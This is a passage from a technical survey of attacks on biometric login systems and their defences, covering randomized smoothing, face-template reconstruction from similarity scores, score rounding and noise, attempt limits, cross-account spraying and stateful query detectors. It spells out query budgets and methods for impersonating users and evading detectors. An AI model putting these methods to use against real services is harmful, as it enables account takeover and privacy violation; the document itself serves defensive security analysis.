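$R$ is the certified radius. No change to the input shorter than $R$ can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.64. The answer therefore stays the same if one feature changes by just under 0.64, or if each of 300 features changes by just under about 0.037.

When there are more than two possible answers, the runner-up matters as well. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, gives the general radius as

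$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

for the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two leading answers. With only "accept" and "reject", $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, and this reduces to the simpler formula.

The noise is much larger than the change it protects against. With 300 features and $\sigma = 0.5$, it moves a vector by about $0.5 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 8.7$, more than 13 times the radius of 0.64. To guarantee protection within that radius, the classifier must recognise a device despite this noise.

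### Smoothing applied to GTID

Garcia and colleagues tried smoothing on GTID with $\sigma = 0.5$, testing it only against an attacker who stops at the first success. Smoothing lowered QuickFuzz's success rate from 7% of pairs to 1%, and HopSkipJump's from 3% to 0%. QuickFuzz's earlier rate of 24% is not comparable because it describes an attacker who uses all 500 queries to impersonate as many devices as possible.

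| Attack, stopping at the first success | GTID | GTID with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| QuickFuzz | 7% | 1% |
| HopSkipJump | 3% | 0% |

The starting rates are more serious than they look. With 13 devices, each attacker has 12 possible victims, so if attackers stop after one success, the highest possible rate is 1/12, or about 8%. A rate of 7% therefore means that nearly every attacker succeeded against a victim, and 1% means that only one or two did. This is an improvement, but nobody has shown how well the smoothed system resists a persistent attacker.

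It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the noise. The original GTID used two neural networks, one for the individual device and one for its type, together with hand-written rules for combining them. The researchers removed these rules when they added smoothing, so the test changed both at once. They obtained similar results for every $\sigma$ they tried, although $\sigma$ should control how much protection smoothing gives. The new decision rule may therefore account for a good part of the improvement. Testing the new rule without noise would have shown how much.

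The certificate probably explains little of the result. It covers only changes shorter than $R$, and the attacks on the original GTID had changed signatures by an average of 66% and 255% of their length. A radius of 0.64 would cover the larger of these only if the signature's length were below about 0.25. The USB system, where HopSkipJump needed a change of 8%, would have been a fairer test of the guarantee. That system uses random forests, and the researchers present smoothing as a defence for neural networks, but the voting procedure works with any classifier.

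### Certificates in empty space

Smoothing guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same near an input, but not that the answer is correct. If an attacker finds an accepted vector in a part of the space where no user's data lies, and most of its noisy copies are also accepted, smoothing certifies that vector just as it would a genuine sample.

A linear classifier makes this precise. It accepts $x$ when $w \cdot x + b > 0$, and the share of accepted noisy copies is

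$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x + b}{\sigma\lVert w\rVert}\right).$$

This is above one half exactly when $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero. The smoothed classifier therefore accepts the same inputs as the original one, and the AR stays the same for any $\sigma$. The linear SVM that accepted 49% of random vectors on the touch data would still accept 49%. The certified radius works out as

$$R = \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

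the distance to the boundary. The random vectors that outscore a user's genuine samples therefore also get larger certificates.

Smoothing can move a curved boundary in either direction. An accepted pocket that is narrow compared with the noise disappears, because most noisy copies of any point in it land outside. QuickFuzz may well have found such pockets in GTID, which would explain why smoothing helped there. But the same effect also removes regions that the defender wants to keep, which makes it hard to combine a tight acceptance region with a large certified radius. If a matcher with 300 features accepts only vectors within a distance of 5 from the template, then with $\sigma = 0.5$ nearly all noisy copies of the template land outside that ball, at a distance of about 8.7, and the smoothed matcher rejects the user. For the matcher to accept even a perfect copy of the template, $\sigma$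 would have to be below about 0.29, and the certified radii would shrink with it.

Speaker identification by distance returns a label without a probability, and *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) gives this as another reason why smoothing does not suit it. That seems a smaller obstacle, since smoothing's vote needs only labels.

The guarantee is most useful to a login system on inputs that the system rejects. If the smoothed classifier rejects an attacker's own face under the victim's name, it also rejects every image within the certified radius of that face, so the attacker has to move farther away or start from another image. A guarantee on an accepted input protects whoever submitted it. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, which platforms use to recognise altered copies of known images. In that setting the attacker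 wants to avoid a match, so the platform benefits from a guarantee that changes within the certified radius won't break one.

Where the system adds the noise also matters. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) points out that smoothing certifies robustness only in the space where the noise is added, and that later processing can change the size of a perturbation by orders of magnitude. Adding noise to the feature vector suits a system that accepts feature vectors, but if the system accepts raw images, this noise certifies nothing directly about them, because a barely visible change to the pixels may shift the features by more than $R$.

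### What smoothing costs

The smoothed GTID refused more genuine devices than before, but Garcia and colleagues don't report how many. Even without noise, their version of the original system recognised only 83% of genuine signatures. A stricter threshold would also have reduced successful attacks and refused more genuine devices, so without the new FRR it is unclear whether smoothing offers a better trade-off. The researchers suspect that their neural network was too small to handle the noise and recommend a more expressive one.

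A smoothed classifier may also decline to answer when the vote is too close. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts these abstentions as failures when calculating certified accuracy. A login system should also count them as failures for legitimate users, who experience an abstention as a refusal.

Certification also takes a lot of computation. The system can only estimate $p$ from a sample of noisy copies, so a valid certificate must use a cautious lower bound on $p$. *LipNeXt* (2026) gives the number of evaluations per image as thousands to tens of thousands, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives it as tens or hundreds of thousands. A certificate can still be wrong, typically with a probability below 0.1%.

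More copies bring diminishing returns. If all 200 copies agree, one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.966, which gives a radius of 0.91 for $\sigma = 0.5$. If all 10,000 agree, the radius is 1.60, which is less than double for fifty times the work. An operator who wants only the majority answer can use far fewer copies, but then the defence does not provide a certificate for each login. A system that checks its user continuously would have to run even this smaller number of copies many times an hour.

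### Tests since 2025

Much of the recent work on smoothing concerns related tasks, such as intrusion detection and audio classification. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) is the closest to authentication. It studies systems that identify people by how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals, using one data set of 14 people and another of five. The attacker knows the model completely and alters the measurements after the receiver has extracted them.

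These systems were hard to fool even without a defence. Attackers who could change a signal by 32% of its length made the system report another person of their choice in 11% of attempts on the first data set and 1% on the second. With changes of 56%, the rates were 18% and 13%. Adversarial training, which trains the model on the most damaging small changes it can find, brought accuracy under attack close to its maximum. Both adversarial training and smoothing preserved good accuracy on unaltered signals, which partly eases the concern about lost accuracy that the GTID test left unresolved.

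The attacker in the Wi-Fi test knows more than the one in the Garcia studies but can change the input less. Every attack starts from a real recording and stays within a fixed distance of it, which is the case smoothing addresses. The two attacks on GTID moved signatures farther than that on average, and a random vector doesn't start from a real input. Good results in the Wi-Fi test therefore don't carry over to the GTID attacks or to random vectors.

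*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) attacked several face recognition models with artificial faces, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand. Models with adversarial training resisted the attack, but one with certified robustness did not, though its certificate may come from a method other than smoothing. A certified model can fail against such an attack because a generated face need not lie within the certified radius of any photograph that the model rejects.

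## Face-comparison services that return a score

The guided attackers in Garcia and colleagues' studies saw only "accept" or "reject". Many face-comparison services also return a score for how alike two faces are. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) describe this as typical of commercial services, citing those of Amazon, Tencent, Kairos and Face++. If an attacker can see the score, a hundred comparisons can be enough to build a picture that the service accepts as the victim.

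### What a score gives away

A score rises whenever a change brings a rejected face closer to the target, so an attacker can use hill climbing, which means keeping the changes that help, dropping the others and trying again. Soutar was the first to propose this against biometric systems, according to *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026). Other researchers later used it on fingerprint and face matchers.

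A score can carry far more information than a decision. If a system accepts one in 10,000 strangers' faces, its decision on a stranger carries about 0.0015 bits on average, because the attacker already expects a rejection. A score from 0 to 100 with two decimal places can carry up to 13 bits.

An attacker who knows the feature vector of every query doesn't even have to climb. For vectors of length 1, the cosine similarity between a query $q$ and the stored template $t$ is

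$$s = q \cdot t = \sum_{j=1}^{d} q_j t_j.$$

The attacker knows $s$ and every $q_j$, so each score provides one linear equation in the $d$ unknown numbers of the template. If the template has 512 numbers, 512 independent queries determine it exactly. If the service returns squared distances, the attacker needs 513 queries, because he has to subtract one equation from the others to remove the squared terms. Rahimi and colleagues trace this method to work by Mohanty that predates deep learning.

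When the service takes images and keeps its feature extractor secret, the attacker doesn't know $q$, and for a long time this meant searching in many small steps. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) claimed to be the first to recover recognisable faces from such a service through similarity scores alone. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) still searches step by step, but only among mixtures of standard face patterns. Kim and colleagues list budgets of 50,000, 20,000 and 4,000 queries for three earlier score-based attacks. An operator who blocked an account after a few hundred comparisons would have stopped all three.

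### A hundred faces prepared in advance

Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, removed the step-by-step search, and *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* developed their approach further. Both attacks rely on well-trained face recognition models arranging faces in much the same way, even when different companies trained them. Two people whose faces get a high similarity score from one model tend to get a high score from another. An attacker can therefore use their own model to approximate one they can't inspect.

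The attacker prepares 100 artificial faces whose feature vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. The service's score for each face shows how far the target lies in that direction. The attacker uses these 100 scores as coordinates to estimate the target's position in their own model. An inverse model, a network that turns feature vectors back into pictures, then produces the face. No query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send all 100 at once. In the 2025 version, the prepared faces share an attribute such as gender or race, and the finished picture usually shows it too.

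A hundred coordinates don't determine 512 numbers, but the attacker only has to get close enough to match. If the target's vector points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions and the attacker learns $k$ coordinates, the best reconstruction has a typical cosine similarity to the target of

$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

For $k = 100$ and $d = 512$, this is 0.44. The 2025 paper uses 0.342 as an example threshold, and 60 coordinates would be enough to reach it. The three open models it tested were most accurate at thresholds between 0.18 and 0.24.

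The main test was against Amazon's CompareFaces service. An attempt counted as a success only if Amazon accepted the picture as one of the target person and the picture showed the intended gender. LFW consists mostly of photographs of white people, while FairFace is more balanced.

| Target photographs | Gender of the artificial face | No scores, default threshold of 0.8 | 100 scores, default threshold of 0.8 | 100 scores, threshold of 0.99 |
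|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Male | 48% | 91% | 6% |
| LFW | Female | 24% | 86% | 5% |
| FairFace | Male | 0.01% | 94% | 14% |
| FairFace | Female | 0% | 91% | 12% |

In the column without scores, the attacker used their own model to build the face from a photograph of the target and hoped that Amazon's model would also match the face to the target. On FairFace this almost never worked, but an attack using 100 scores worked more than nine times out of ten.

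Amazon recommends a threshold of 0.99 for law enforcement. The paper gives 13.7% as the attack's highest success rate at that threshold, but a separate test in it, on 500 people from a collection of celebrity photographs, reached 41%. Against Tencent's service, the attack succeeded for 56–82% of LFW targets at the lower of two thresholds.

The count of 100 queries leaves out a calibration step. To correct for differences between the two models, the attacker also needs the service's scores for every pair of prepared faces, which takes 4,950 comparisons if they submit each pair once. None of these comparisons involves a victim, and the attacker can reuse the results against everyone. Without the correction, success in the tests above fell to 58–72% at the default threshold and below 1.5% at a threshold of 0.99.

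In these tests, the researchers supplied the target's photograph. An attacker who has a photograph of the victim and can inject images could just submit the photograph. Scores are more useful to an attacker who has no photograph and can only compare faces with the one enrolled on the server. The attack also works in that case, because the reconstruction uses the target's scores and not the picture. A login system is exposed to this attack only if its scores leave the server.

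In another experiment in the paper, the researchers used scores from Amazon's service to make profile pictures of people who looked nothing like them but still matched their faces. They then passed the live face checks of Bumble, Badoo and Tinder with these pictures. Bumble and Badoo are known to use Amazon's service. An app can't prevent this attack by hiding its own scores, because anyone can rent the same matcher.

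### Returning only a decision

The 2025 paper calls decision-only output a straightforward defence but does not test it. It would severely limit this particular attack, because the system would reject nearly all of the prepared faces and the attacker would learn very little from a hundred rejections.

Rahimi and colleagues worked out what an attacker can still do with decisions alone. Their attacker has a feature-vector interface to a matcher that accepts everything within a set distance of the template. The attacker first submits the vectors of many real faces until one matches, which takes $1/\text{FMR}$ attempts on average. Starting from this vector, they look for the edge of the acceptance region in $d+1$ random directions, and each decision halves the interval in which the edge must lie. The template is at the centre of the sphere on which these points lie, and the attacker can find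 it by solving linear equations. With $P$ halvings per direction, the expected total is

$$\frac{1}{\text{FMR}} + P\,(d+1).$$

For an FMR of one in 10,000, 512 numbers and ten halvings, the total is 10,000 + 5,130 = 15,130 attempts, about 30 times as many as with scores. Rahimi and colleagues then produced face images from the recovered templates, and the system accepted these images more than 98% of the time.

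An attacker who only wants to log in can stop at the first match, which takes about 10,000 attempts if the service returns only decisions and 100 if it returns scores. Returning only decisions also makes a stricter threshold more useful, because an FMR of one in a million raises the search for a first match to a million attempts. The remaining 5,130 attempts reveal the victim's face, which violates the victim's privacy and may help the attacker elsewhere.

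The attacked systems stored their templates with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compare encrypted vectors without decrypting them. This keeps the template secret from the server but doesn't protect it from someone who can collect enough answers, so a service also needs to limit what each answer reveals.

Legitimate users lose nothing if the app returns only a decision, since a login page needs only a yes or no. A developer who rents a matcher still receives the score and can use it to set a threshold, as long as the app doesn't pass the score on to users.

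### Rounding the score

Rounding the scores keeps a hill-climbing attacker from seeing whether a small change to an image helped. Andy Adler showed in 2004 that an attacker can still regenerate face images from rounded scores. One way is to bring an image to the edge of a rounding step, where even a tiny improvement changes the rounded score. *Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems Against Composite Face Reconstruction Attack* (2020) reports that rounding also fails to stop an evolutionary attack, which generates new candidate faces from the best earlier ones. The paper says its experiment "proves" this, but an experiment can show it only for the rounding steps tested.

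The attack with 100 prepared faces needs little precision in the scores. For a target in a random direction, the cosine similarities with the prepared faces have a standard deviation of 0.044, as calculated earlier for 512 dimensions. Rounded to one decimal place, about three quarters of them become 0 and almost all the rest become 0.1 or −0.1. If the attacker's model matched the target's perfectly, a reconstruction from these rounded values would still reach a similarity of about 0.37, compared with 0.44 from exact scores. In practice the models differ, and the loss from rounding might be enough to make the attack fail.

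Coarse rounding could work better on the confidence scores that commercial services return. These services convert similarity to confidence with an S-shaped curve, which pushes strangers' scores close to zero. In one Amazon example from the 2025 paper, two unrelated faces scored 0.0101 and 0.0170 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the service reported every score below 0.1 as zero, an attacker couldn't tell these two apart. Since all the prepared faces are strangers to the target, the attacker would lose most of the coordinates. An attacker using hill climbing could still start from a lookalike that scores above the cut-off. The 2025 paper doesn't discuss rounding as a defence, so these estimates come from arithmetic rather than a tested attack.

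Rounding costs legitimate users nothing if the system makes its decision on the exact score and rounds only the number it reports.

### Adding noise to the score

The 2025 paper suggests adding noise to the returned score, which it expects to lower both the attack's success and the system's accuracy. It did not test this either, but one can calculate the effect for an attacker whose model matches the target's perfectly. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ makes the reconstructed vector longer without bringing it any closer to the target, so the typical similarity falls to

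$$\frac{\sqrt{k/d}}{\sqrt{1 + d\sigma^2}}.$$

The attacker then needs about $d\tau^2(1 + d\sigma^2)$ different faces to reach a threshold $\tau$. The table uses $d = 512$ and $\tau = 0.342$. Its last column shows the effect on a legitimate user if the noisy score is also used to decide the login.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Similarity with 100 faces | Faces needed to match | Refusals of a genuine sample 0.05 above the threshold |
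|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 60 | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.43 | 63 | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 137 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 367 | 31% |

With noise of 0.05, an attacker who sends each of 100 faces once falls short of the threshold. If the service draws new noise for every answer, the attacker can send each face 25 times and average the scores. This takes 2,500 queries, reduces the noise to $0.05/\sqrt{25} = 0.01$ and restores a similarity of 0.43. Adding more noise increases the number of repetitions needed, but averaging can overcome any amount of it.

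An operator can prevent averaging by computing the noise from the submitted image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same noise. The attacker can still get new noise by changing a single pixel. Even without this change, 137 different faces would be enough, because each face gets its own noise and the errors partly cancel in the reconstruction. Adding 37 faces also takes far fewer queries than submitting the first hundred 25 times each.

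Fixing the noise for each image doesn't prevent legitimate users from being wrongly refused, because they submit a new photograph at every login. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a user whose photograph scores 0.05 above the threshold is refused 16% of the time. An impostor who scores 0.05 below it gets in just as often, and has a 58% chance of getting in at least once in five attempts if the noise is new each time. An operator can avoid both errors by using the exact score to make the decision and adding noise only to the score it returns.

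### Stricter thresholds and longer feature vectors

Without noise, the attacker needs about $d\tau^2$ coordinates, so a higher threshold or a longer feature vector increases the number of queries, but only modestly. With 512 dimensions, raising the threshold from 0.342 to 0.5 increases the number from 60 to 128, and doubling the dimensions with the threshold still at 0.342 increases it to 120.

The formula also assumes that faces are spread evenly over the space, which they aren't. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim and colleagues chose the 100 directions in which real faces vary most. With exact coordinates and a perfect inverse model, the average similarity was 0.64. Evenly spread vectors would give that result in about 245 dimensions. Making the vector longer would therefore add storage and computing but would hardly slow the attack unless faces varied in the new dimensions. The 2025 paper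 proposed longer vectors without testing them. According to that paper, current models use between 128 and 1,024 numbers.

The evidence on stricter thresholds is better, and recent results show that they blocked most of the 2024 attack's reconstructed faces because the attack was imprecise. When Kim and colleagues ran that attack against an open model at an FMR of one in a million, only about 0.2% of the faces passed. They then reduced three errors in the attack: the mismatch between the two models, the part of the target's vector outside the 100 directions, and the inaccuracy of the inverse model. With the same 100 queries per victim, they got past Amazon's strict threshold of 99 out of 100 for 92.8% of LFW targets, and for 95.2% and 96.9% in two other collections. Against open models at an FMR of one in a million, they succeeded for 33–89% of targets.

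A developer can also train a model to keep each person's photographs closer together, so that a higher threshold rejects fewer genuine ones. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* tested a prototype with a threshold of about 0.3, compared with about 0.2 for ordinary models. The share of artificial faces that matched their targets was 97–100% on two ordinary models and 3–16% on the prototype. This is the most promising result among the paper's own defences, but the prototype was tested only against the 2025 attack, before Kim and colleagues made it more precise. The prototype also differed in its training method and data, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement. The paper doesn't report how many genuine photographs the prototype rejects.

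Such a figure can change how a defence is judged. In the same paper, the adversarially trained models that resisted the attack completely also refused 48–87% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a thousand, so a login system could not use them at that setting. The researchers suspect that these models score faces so differently from the attacker's own model that the scores mislead an attacker who uses them as coordinates.

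### Adding noise to the query

A service can also add noise to the submitted image and score the altered copy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied this for image classifiers in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Their defence uses one noisy copy per query, whereas randomised smoothing takes a vote over many. They argue that a vote could help the attacker by making the answers steadier.

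A hill climber compares the scores of two slightly different images. If the service's noise is larger than the difference between them, the comparison often points the wrong way. Qin and colleagues show that the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. When they let one of these attacks take steps as large as the noise, it almost never failed, although *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) had claimed that even small noise neutralises most of them.

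The table shows their results for the Square attack, which changes square patches at random positions. The attacker knew about the noise, could make up to 10,000 queries, and could adjust the step size and average repeated answers.

| Defence | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Failed attacks | Accuracy on ImageNet | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 2% | 74.9% | 0% |
| Noise | 93.6% | 12% | 73.0% | 10% |
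| More noise, model fine-tuned on noisy images | 92.4% | 38% | 71.2% | 15% |
| More noise, adversarially trained model | 87.4% | 73% | 58.2% | 39% |

Noise alone lowered accuracy by two or three percentage points and still let about nine attacks in ten succeed. It worked better against some other attacks. On CIFAR-10, an attack that estimates the best direction from many scores failed 48% of the time with noise, compared with 3% without it. Combining noise with adversarial training gave the strongest protection but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by almost 17 points.

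Averaging out noise on the score recovers the original score, but this noise passes through the network before it affects the answer, so averaging gives the score of a slightly blurred classifier. The difference matters little to an attacker who only has to fool the blurred classifier. In a test with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per step reduced the share of failed Square attacks from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. Two attacks that need many steps failed slightly more often with averaging on ImageNet, because it used up their query budget.

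In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) add the noise to intermediate layers of the network instead. They report better resistance to score-based and decision-based attacks, with minimal loss of accuracy and no need for adversarial training.

Attackers in Qin and colleagues' tests could make only small changes to the image and succeeded if they got any wrong label, whereas an impersonator can submit any picture but has to match one particular person. The 100 prepared faces differ completely from one another, so the ratio of noise to step size is very low and query noise should do little against them. This would need to be tested on a face matcher.

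### Whether the law requires a score

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* sets aside decision-only output because it might violate the EU's AI Act and data protection law (GDPR). According to the paper, both laws give people a right to an explanation, which services usually provide as confidence scores. For an ordinary login, the laws' texts give this argument little support.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a person significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk systems may ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes remote biometric identification, which searches for a person among many. That entry excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. A one-to-one face login therefore falls outside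 that entry, although another entry could cover it, for instance if the login is part of a system that decides on public benefits.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can request meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A failed login will rarely qualify if the user can get in another way, but an automated refusal to open a bank account might. Even when a decision qualifies, the operator must explain it only to the person it concerns, and the article doesn't require a score in every response. A similarity score of 0.31 doesn't explain much, since it doesn't show why the two photographs failed to match. An operator can keep the exact scores on the server and explain a disputed refusal later, after checking who is asking.

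## Limiting attempts and recognising related queries

At an FMR of one in 10,000, an attacker needs about 10,000 attempts to get a first match, but this protects users only if the service stops the attacker long before then. Most services rely on an attempt limit, which counts failures regardless of what the attacker sent. A service can also use stateful detection, which compares each new query with stored earlier ones to look for signs of an attack in progress.

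An attempt limit protects a single account well if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. It is much less effective against an attacker who tries many accounts a few times each. Stateful detection could help there, but it was designed for image classifiers, where honest queries are mostly unrelated. In a face login, one user's honest queries are related because they all show the same face.

### Current rules for biometric attempts

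NIST allows five consecutive failed biometric attempts, or ten if the system has adequate presentation attack detection (PAD), which looks for fakes held up to the sensor. After that, the system must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with PAD, it must switch off biometric login and offer another factor if the user has one available. Agencies may set lower limits. The online version of the rules has the same limits as of August 2026.

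An attacker who waits out the minimum delays can make 50 attempts in about 23 minutes and 100 in about 45. BIO iTC, a group that writes biometric requirements for Common Criteria, objected to NIST's draft because a fixed 30-second timeout seemed to exclude other lockout schemes. The final text sets 30 seconds as a minimum.

NIST requires presentation attack detection (PAD) for faces, so compliant face logins get the higher attempt limits. NIST allows these limits because PAD mitigates presentation attacks. But an attacker who submits feature vectors bypasses any check on the image, so they get twice as many attempts even though PAD doesn't affect them.

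The compatibility requirements for Android 17 sort a phone's biometric sensors into three classes, according to how often fakes and impostors get past them and how well the phone protects the processing. After at most 20 failures, the phone must ask for the PIN, pattern or password, and it must impose a wait of at least 90 seconds before then. A 30-second pause after five failures is strongly recommended but not required. After three failures with a sensor from either of the two weaker classes, the phone must ask for the PIN or a biometric of the strongest class.

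Android counts a failure only if the sensor captured an adequate sample, so a smudged fingerprint need not use up an attempt. When too many failures lock one sensor, the phone must also lock every sensor of a lower class. Otherwise an attacker could move from the fingerprint reader to a weaker face sensor and start again.

The table shows the chance of at least one success against a single account, assuming independent attempts. The first row uses the highest false acceptance rate that Android permits and the second uses NIST's highest FMR. The last two rows use the average AR of two face systems in the 2020 experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

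| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 15 in 100 | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A limit of 100 attempts is reasonable for some login methods and too generous for others. NIST illustrates its general limit of 100 with a six-digit one-time code, which an attacker has a 0.01% chance of guessing in 100 attempts. Against a biometric system at the highest permitted false match rate, 100 attempts are a hundred times as likely to succeed.

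NIST's limits also apply only to consecutive failures, so the owner's next successful login resets the count. An attacker who makes four attempts a day on the account of someone who logs in daily will usually stay below the limit of five. At an FMR of one in 10,000, the attacker's 1,460 attempts over a year have about a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator can prevent this by also limiting total failures per month.

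### A few attempts on each of many accounts

At a false match rate of one in 10,000, an attacker who makes five attempts on one account has about a 0.05% chance of getting in. With five attempts on each of 10,000 accounts, the attacker has about a 99% chance of getting into at least one and will get into five on average, yet no account records more than five failures. Attackers use the same method against passwords, where it is called password spraying.

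Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, calculated how the number of users affects such an attack. They start with a system that compares each input with all $N$ users at once. An attacker who doesn't learn from earlier answers then needs about

$$\frac{\ln 2}{N \cdot \text{FMR}}$$

inputs for an even chance of matching someone. If the system asks for a username, the attacker has to submit each input $N$ times, once per account, so the total number of logins is about $\ln 2/\text{FMR}$ however many users there are. More users don't make this attack cheaper, but they do give the attacker more attempts before any limit applies. With $L$ attempts per account, an even chance of success takes

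$$\frac{\ln 2}{L \cdot \text{FMR}}$$

accounts. For $L = 5$, that is about 1,400 accounts at an FMR of one in 10,000 and about 139,000 at one in a million.

Some worked examples in *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* disagree with its formulas. For a system with ten users and an FMR of one in a million, the paper gives at most 10 bits of security, or about 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives about 69,000 attempts, or 16 bits. The paper also compares biometric systems with the 112 to 128 bits expected of cryptography, and finds that all of them fall far short. That standard is appropriate when an attacker has stolen a protected database and can test guesses on their own computer, where no attempt limit applies. The paper lists several template protection schemes that allow such offline guessing. But the standard is too strict for a login server that blocks an account after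 100 failures.

Spreading attempts over many accounts also helps an attacker who sends random vectors, because the attempts reach any users with an unusually high AR. In the voice system with a random forest, one user's AR was close to 1, so an attacker who sent one random vector to each account would almost certainly get into that user's account and would cause at most one failure on each of the others.

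Enrolled users may also be able to impersonate each other without crafting any input. In a near-collision, which Durbet and colleagues call a weak collision, two users' templates are close enough to match. Among $N$ users there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so the chance of at least one near-collision is roughly

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^{N(N-1)/2}.$$

This is the birthday problem, in which a group of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. At an FMR of one in 10,000, a group of 118 users has an even chance of containing a matching pair. At one in a million, it takes about 1,180 users, although the paper's text gives about 100. With 10,000 users and an FMR of one in 10,000, the expected number of matching pairs is about 5,000.

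A near-collision is harmless until one of the two people tries the other's account. But an insider who submits their own face once under each of 9,999 other usernames has a 63% chance of getting into at least one account at an FMR of one in 10,000. Lowering the FMR to one in a million cuts that chance to 1%. A stricter limit on attempts per account doesn't help, because the attack uses only one attempt on each.

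To notice such attacks, an operator has to count failures across accounts, for example per network address, per device and for the whole service. If 10,000 users log in once a day and 5% of honest attempts fail, the service records about 500 failures a day. An attack of 50,000 attempts in one day is easy to spot, but the same attack spread over a year adds only about 137 failures a day. The operator may overlook these extra failures if the requests come from many addresses.

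NIST's rule that a biometric must be used with a physical authenticator is a stronger obstacle, because an attacker needs each victim's device before any attempt on that account can succeed. Trying a few faces against many accounts, the equivalent of password spraying, is therefore mainly a danger to services that accept a face alone.

### What a limit costs users

If a user's attempts each failed independently 5% of the time, five failures in a row would occur about once in 3.2 million logins. Real failures probably come in runs, because a bandaged finger or a dark room affects every attempt. Suppose something makes 90% of a user's attempts fail on one day in a hundred, and the rate on other days is low enough to keep the average at 5%. A user who logs in once a day would then reach five failures about once every 170 days. NIST recommends a refusal rate below 5% but sets no target for runs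 of failures, so two systems with the same refusal rate could lock out very different numbers of people.

A limit per account also lets an attacker lock the owner out on purpose. To make this harder, NIST suggests checking that the visitor isn't a bot, increasing the wait after failed attempts from 30 seconds to as much as an hour, or judging attempts by signs such as location and browser. Longer waits slow the attacker but also delay the owner. An operator can reduce this problem by keeping a separate count for devices the owner has used before, or by checking the physical authenticator before accepting a biometric sample.

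A lockout sends both the owner and the attacker to the fallback method. For a PIN that unlocks a key on the user's device, NIST requires at least four digits, recommends six, and allows at most ten consecutive failures. Ten guesses have a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN, the same chance as ten attempts against a classifier with a false match rate of one in 10,000. An attacker who has the phone can try both, which gives a total chance of about 0.2%. The real figure is higher because people often choose easily guessed PINs, and NIST recommends refusing the most common ones.

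On Android phones, protected hardware limits guesses at a PIN, pattern or password. When too many wrong PINs trigger a delay, the phone must also switch off biometrics so that an attacker can't alternate between the two. These limits don't stop someone from deliberately locking the biometric sensor and then watching the owner type the PIN.

### How stateful detection works

Guided attackers usually send a long series of slightly altered copies of one input. A stateful detector reduces every query to a compact fingerprint, stores it, and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier queries. It raises an alarm when a new query is too close to an old one, or when many queries form a cluster.

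The first such detector, from 2020, compared each query only with others from the same account, so attackers could evade it by using several accounts. Blacklight, from 2022, keeps one database for all accounts. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) explain how it works in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. Blacklight rounds the pixel values, splits the image into windows, and computes a hash (a short code that is the same only for identical content) for each window. Rounding removes tiny changes, and an altered patch affects only some of the windows, so most hashes recur from one attack query to the next. To save time, Blacklight compares only a random selection of the hashes.

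In 2023, an adaptive attack called OARS defeated Blacklight and several other detectors. It treats each alarm as information and looks for changes that the detector doesn't notice. Lee and colleagues found another weakness in the selection of windows. Suppose two images share $\alpha$ matching windows out of $N$ and the detector checks the same $r$ random positions in both. It misses every match with a probability of about

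$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $r = 50$, the detector misses the similarity 36% of the time if 20 windows match, but 90% of the time if only two do. An attacker can therefore make small changes that break most of the matches while the images still look alike. Checking more windows makes the detector harder to evade but slower.

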